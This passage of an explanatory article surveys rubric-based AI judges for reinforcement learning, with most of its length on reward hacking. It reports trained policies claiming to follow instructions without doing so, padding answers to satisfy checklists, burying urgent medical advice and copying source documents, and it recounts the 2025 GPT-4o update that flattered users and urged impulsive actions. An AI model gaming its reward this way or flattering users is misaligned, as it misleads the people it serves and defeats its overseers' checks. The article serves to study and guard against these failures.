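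Agreement with students also doesn't show that a judge is right. The researchers had an expert work out the correct answers to questions about code, mathematics and logic, and these answers were closer to the students' verdicts than to GPT-4's. Judges have improved greatly since then, but this shows why a developer should check a judge separately for each kind of task.

A rubric can partly make up for a weak judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* tested judges of different sizes on answers approved by medical practitioners and on altered versions of them. Every judge preferred the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. When the small Qwen-7B model supplied the training reward, using rubrics instead of direct ratings raised the resulting policy's score by 4.7 points.

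The order of the responses can also affect a judge that compares them side by side. On one benchmark, Kawabata and Sugawara therefore counted an answer as correct only if the judge picked the right response in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%. Tulu3-8B scored 22.7% before training and 39.8% with C2, while Qwen3-8B went from 60.9% to 63.5%. Scoring each response separately avoids this order effect.

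Judges that only read a response can also miscount. In an example from Liu and Wang, a user asks for college advice in which the letter "p" appears at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other has 13. Rubric-ARM chose the response with 13 in all six attempts, regardless of the order of the responses, even though its rubric included the right rule. ReVeR's judge, which can write and run short Python programs, counted the letters and chose correctly every time.

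Better counting doesn't settle how much a rule should matter. ReVeR gives one point for every hard rule a response meets and adds less than one point for all the graded principles together:

reward = hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

Suppose the rubric for the sky example has two hard rules, the 80-word limit and the ban on "wavelength", and two principles, accuracy and suitability for a child. Response A, which is true but too long, meets one rule and might score 95 for accuracy and 90 for suitability, for a reward of 1.92. Response B, which is false, meets both rules and might score 5 and 90, for a reward of 2.47. The false answer gets the higher reward even though the judge scored it very low for accuracy. The rubric would have to make accuracy a hard rule to prevent this.

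### Better judges, worse policies

Liu and Wang also tested whether a judge that predicts preferences better trains a better policy. They used four judges to train the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first with DPO and then with GRPO. The last two columns give the policies' average scores on tests of instruction-following and general quality:

| Judge | Accuracy on preferences | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
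|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| OpenRubrics judge | 63.9% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3% | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR | 68.1% | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, after extra training | 69.1% | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Rubric-ARM was more accurate than the OpenRubrics judge, but training with it under GRPO left the policy worse at following instructions than before. The policy learned to claim that its responses followed the instructions instead of following them. Its score on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, rose by 9 points, while its average on IFEval, which uses programs to check responses, fell from 77.0% to 73.8%.

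DPO may have been safer because the judge only had to pick the best and worst of eight responses from the original model. Under GRPO, the policy keeps producing new kinds of response, and any that the judge overrates become more common. A preference benchmark can't reveal this weakness because its responses are fixed.

ReVeR's judges produced the best policies with both methods, so a judge's accuracy is still informative. But instruction-following tests make up much of the average, and they suit a judge that can run code. The results may not carry over to medical advice or creative writing, where less can be checked by counting.

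### What people still do

Experts still decide what a good answer in their field requires, as physicians did for HealthBench. For LexReward, legal experts compared models' responses with reference answers, looked for mistakes and turned what they found into criteria.

Anticipating mistakes seems especially hard to automate. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that leaving the generated pitfalls out of the rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score. The paper suggests that predicting a model's most common or serious errors often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

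Developers also test their AI judges against human judgments. Melikidze and colleagues, who used an AI judge for all their annotations, say that they don't aim to fully replace human preferences. People are still useful when a judge is unsure about a case. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, sending only those cases to people gave better results than relying on the AI alone.

People also have to settle matters of taste and value, such as what the rule about response length should be. An AI judge can then apply that rule consistently.

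## Do models learn to satisfy the rubric without answering better?

When an AI judge applies a rule consistently, the easiest way for the policy to score well may not be to answer better. A judge's score reflects a response's real quality plus some error. These errors partly cancel out across a random set of responses, but reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring responses, which include those the judge overrated. If the judge slightly overrates long answers, the policy's answers tend to grow longer during training, and length accounts for a growing share of the reward.

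Learning to satisfy the rubric without answering better is a form of reward hacking, which also affects learned preference rewards. With a rubric, it can happen because the judge credits items that a response doesn't meet, the rubric omits something important, or easy points offset a serious fault when a program adds up the scores.

### Overoptimizing a learned preference

*RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who trained against one learned reward model and used a second, "gold" model as a stand-in for true quality. Beyond a certain point, more training against the learned reward lowered the gold score. A policy can therefore get worse while its reward keeps rising. Because the gold standard was a model, the study can't show when human judges would notice the decline.

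Models commonly raise their scores by making answers longer without making them better. According to *Rubrics as Rewards*, preference reward models tend to overfit length, formatting and annotators' biases. For instance, one HelpSteer3 reward model often scored long wrong answers above short correct ones. The annotators who label training data for such models can also mistake assertive wording for accuracy.

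The best-known failure in a released chatbot was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

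The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. As in the example of the letters to the landlord, changing the weights can change which response scores highest.

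OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so it is unclear how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it also measured whether people liked the responses.

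### Judges that give credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated judges' mistakes from flaws in the rubric. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then scored the same responses with the same rubrics.

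At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the rubric items the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three outside judges. With the weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Both judges made similar mistakes. They credited items that a response only partly met, inferred claims it never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. For example, if an item requires both the maximum dose of a painkiller and the time to leave between doses, a judge might credit a response that gives only the dose.

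The mistakes also affected results on HealthBench, an outside test. The medical policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still high. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training.

### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. The three outside judges compared the original model with the medical policy trained using the stronger judge. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

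In their ratings on a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, and less than 9% was on checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The trained policy wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the link between the rubrics' weighting and these results is a correlation. They did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem.

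In *Aligning Autoresearch*, which Meta announced in September 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues found a similar problem in writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge, and the judges saw each pair in both orders.

The judges preferred the model's section to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and judge. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time. The early rubrics were long lists of the paper's claims, methods and results, so writers scored well if they tried to summarise the whole paper and lost points if they sensibly left most of it out.

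Li and colleagues assume the expert's section was better in each case and report no blind human comparison between the originals and the replacements. The judges may sometimes have been right, but the 100% result is hard to explain that way because the researchers had selected high-quality papers.

### When easy points offset a serious fault

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot, "My two-month-old has a fever." A baby that young with a fever needs urgent medical care. Suppose also that the rubric has five items: urgent care, warning signs, fluids, clothing and how to take a temperature. Response A tells the parent to get care now and lists warning signs. Response B covers every item except urgent care.

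| Rule for combining the items | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Triple weight for urgent care | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reward of 0 if urgent care is missing | 0.40 | 0 |

With equal weights, the dangerous response scores twice as high as the safe one, and tripling the weight of the crucial item only produces a tie. The problem comes from adding up the item scores, since the judge made no mistakes and the rubric includes the crucial item.

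*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medicine, science, dialogue and writing, with a separate policy for each subject. The reward was the usual weighted sum of checklist items.

For medicine, they measured hacking as a gap between two scores. Coverage was the ordinary HealthBench score, based on each conversation's own checklist. Appropriateness used criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers had kept out of training. These include whether a response states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The same AI judge, which had played no part in training, produced both scores:

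| Qwen3-4B, medicine | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric (the proposed remedy) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In one case, the trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Shortening responses by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

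The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test didn't lower it at all.

The effect varied by subject. On comparable measures of appropriateness, training on the weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two AI judges without a rubric also preferred the trained policy's writing almost every time. They tended to prefer its dialogue too, despite the lower appropriateness score, so the evidence of harm in dialogue is mixed. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but suggest that a writing policy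 may work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

ProRubric has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. A response gets a group's points only if it meets every item in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the fever example, urgent care and warning signs might form one group and the three home-care items another. With triple weight on urgent care, Response A would win by 0.57 to 0.43. With equal weights, B would still win by 0.60 to 0.40, because the score still adds up points from different groups.

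ProRubric also did better than the weighted sum on both writing benchmarks and on Arena-Hard, the dialogue test. In medicine, however, it recovered less than half of the lost appropriateness, and its responses were more than three times as long as the original model's. Having the judge read the unchanged checklist and give one overall score worked about as well there, which suggests that the main benefit comes from not rewarding each item separately.

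In medicine, the simpler method of training the model to imitate example responses from the same dataset did better still. The model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but its score fell on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions.

The paper attributes the problem to adding up item scores, while Mahmoud and colleagues attributed it to missing criteria. Both explanations seem partly right. Changing only how the item scores were combined recovered a third or more of the loss in medicine, but the original checklists also had no item that penalised burying the key advice in unrequested material.

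### Equal weights with unequal effects

Even if a developer gives every item the same weight, some can affect the reward more than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges whose scores reflect how strongly they favour "yes" over "no" on each item. They define an item's reward gain as:

gain = average score when responses meet the item − average score when they don't

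If one item has a gain of 20 and two others have gains of 6 each, a response that meets only the first will usually score higher than one that meets only the other two, even though all three items have equal weights.

Rescaling the scores to give every item the same gain usually made the rankings worse, even though Fan and colleagues did it using the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With the judge Mistral-7B, the share of response groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that an item with a small gain needs a large adjustment, which also magnifies the random error in its scores.

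Unequal gains can also help, by widening the better response's lead. On the first dataset, the judge ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limit how far any one item can separate two responses, instead of equalising the gains. Their method ranked responses better than the alternatives they tested and, as a training reward, gave the best score on WritingBench. The method assumes that a response meeting more items is better, so it wouldn't fix the fever example.

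### Penalties

The standard penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces reward hacking partly because it reduces how much the model learns. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness left both of the trained model's scores close to those of the original model.

Penalizing one symptom of reward hacking can make another worse. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, using easily computed measures such as word overlap as the reward. The models learned to copy the documents, and a judge that checks only faithfulness would rate those answers highly. Adding a penalty for bad formatting, a common defence against hacking, pushed the copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 for another fix used alone. On questions about medical research, the trained models averaged 21% accuracy,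 compared with 51% before training.

Measuring the desired property directly seems more promising. When Li and colleagues trained a model to continue stories, its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. They then added a program that rewarded the model for resembling the human text in features such as sentence length and punctuation. The average fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed the same.

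### Critical items that veto the reward

*CARE* (2026) uses a stricter gate than the one built for RedNote's search feature, reducing the whole reward to zero if a response violates any item designed to prevent hacking. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a similar veto for image generators. If a check detects a known exploit, it cancels any positive preference reward. Avoiding the exploit earns nothing, which prevents the problem in the earlier painkiller example, where a refusal earned points for avoiding a pitfall.

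The arithmetic is sound, but a veto works only for faults that someone has anticipated and the judge can recognise. A false alarm also removes the reward for a good response. In ProRubric, removing the failure conditions lowered medical appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a small difference given how much the results varied between training runs. A version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, so the all-or-nothing rule may not matter much.

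### Rubrics revised during training

Meta's remedy has the most encouraging results, although most come from AI judges. Li and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics scored the experts' sections higher than a model's. They trained Qwen3.5-27B with those rubrics, looked for ways the trained model still fell short of the experts, revised the rubrics and trained again.

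Revision was necessary because the first round of training lowered the policy's score on rubrics it had not trained on. On a scale where the human original scores 10, the policy reached 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the next set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round of training on both sets brought that score back to 10.4. The policy then scored 9.6 on a third set, which the researchers used only for testing, up from 8.4 before any training.

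After one round of training each, the score for continuing stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge they used in training was too weak for the Wikipedia task.

When Meta announced the work, one of the researchers wrote on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence was 38 judgments by the researchers themselves. In blind comparisons, they preferred the trained policy to the original model by 16 to 2 for sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 for stories. These large margins show that the policy improved on the original model, but they don't show that it writes as well as an expert.

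Other methods change the rubric with less work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at every training step, so the policy can't rely on one fixed template. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Dropping items can't add a missing criterion, and early repairs can miss faults that appear only as the policy changes.

### Fresh human labels and held-out judges

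New human judgments can reveal faults that nobody thought to put in the rubric, so developers often repeat the collection stage of RLHF. How much this helps depends largely on what people judge. The thumbs ratings for GPT-4o were also new human labels, but they probably made the problem worse, while the expert testers who had spent time with the model sensed that something was wrong. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether collecting new labels during training would have prevented the decline, so the case for doing so rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

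Of the methods for detecting reward hacking, held-out judges have the strongest evidence, but they prevent it only if the developer acts on the results. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward from the weak judge used in training did not indicate that training should stop, even after the held-out judges' scores had peaked. Held-out judges using the same rubric exposed the training judge's mistakes, but they revealed what the rubric had left out only when they judged without it.

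Running three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each training run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the outside judges' rubric scores, and it peaked within 100 training steps of when those scores did. But because it is based on the same rubric, it can't detect a missing criterion.
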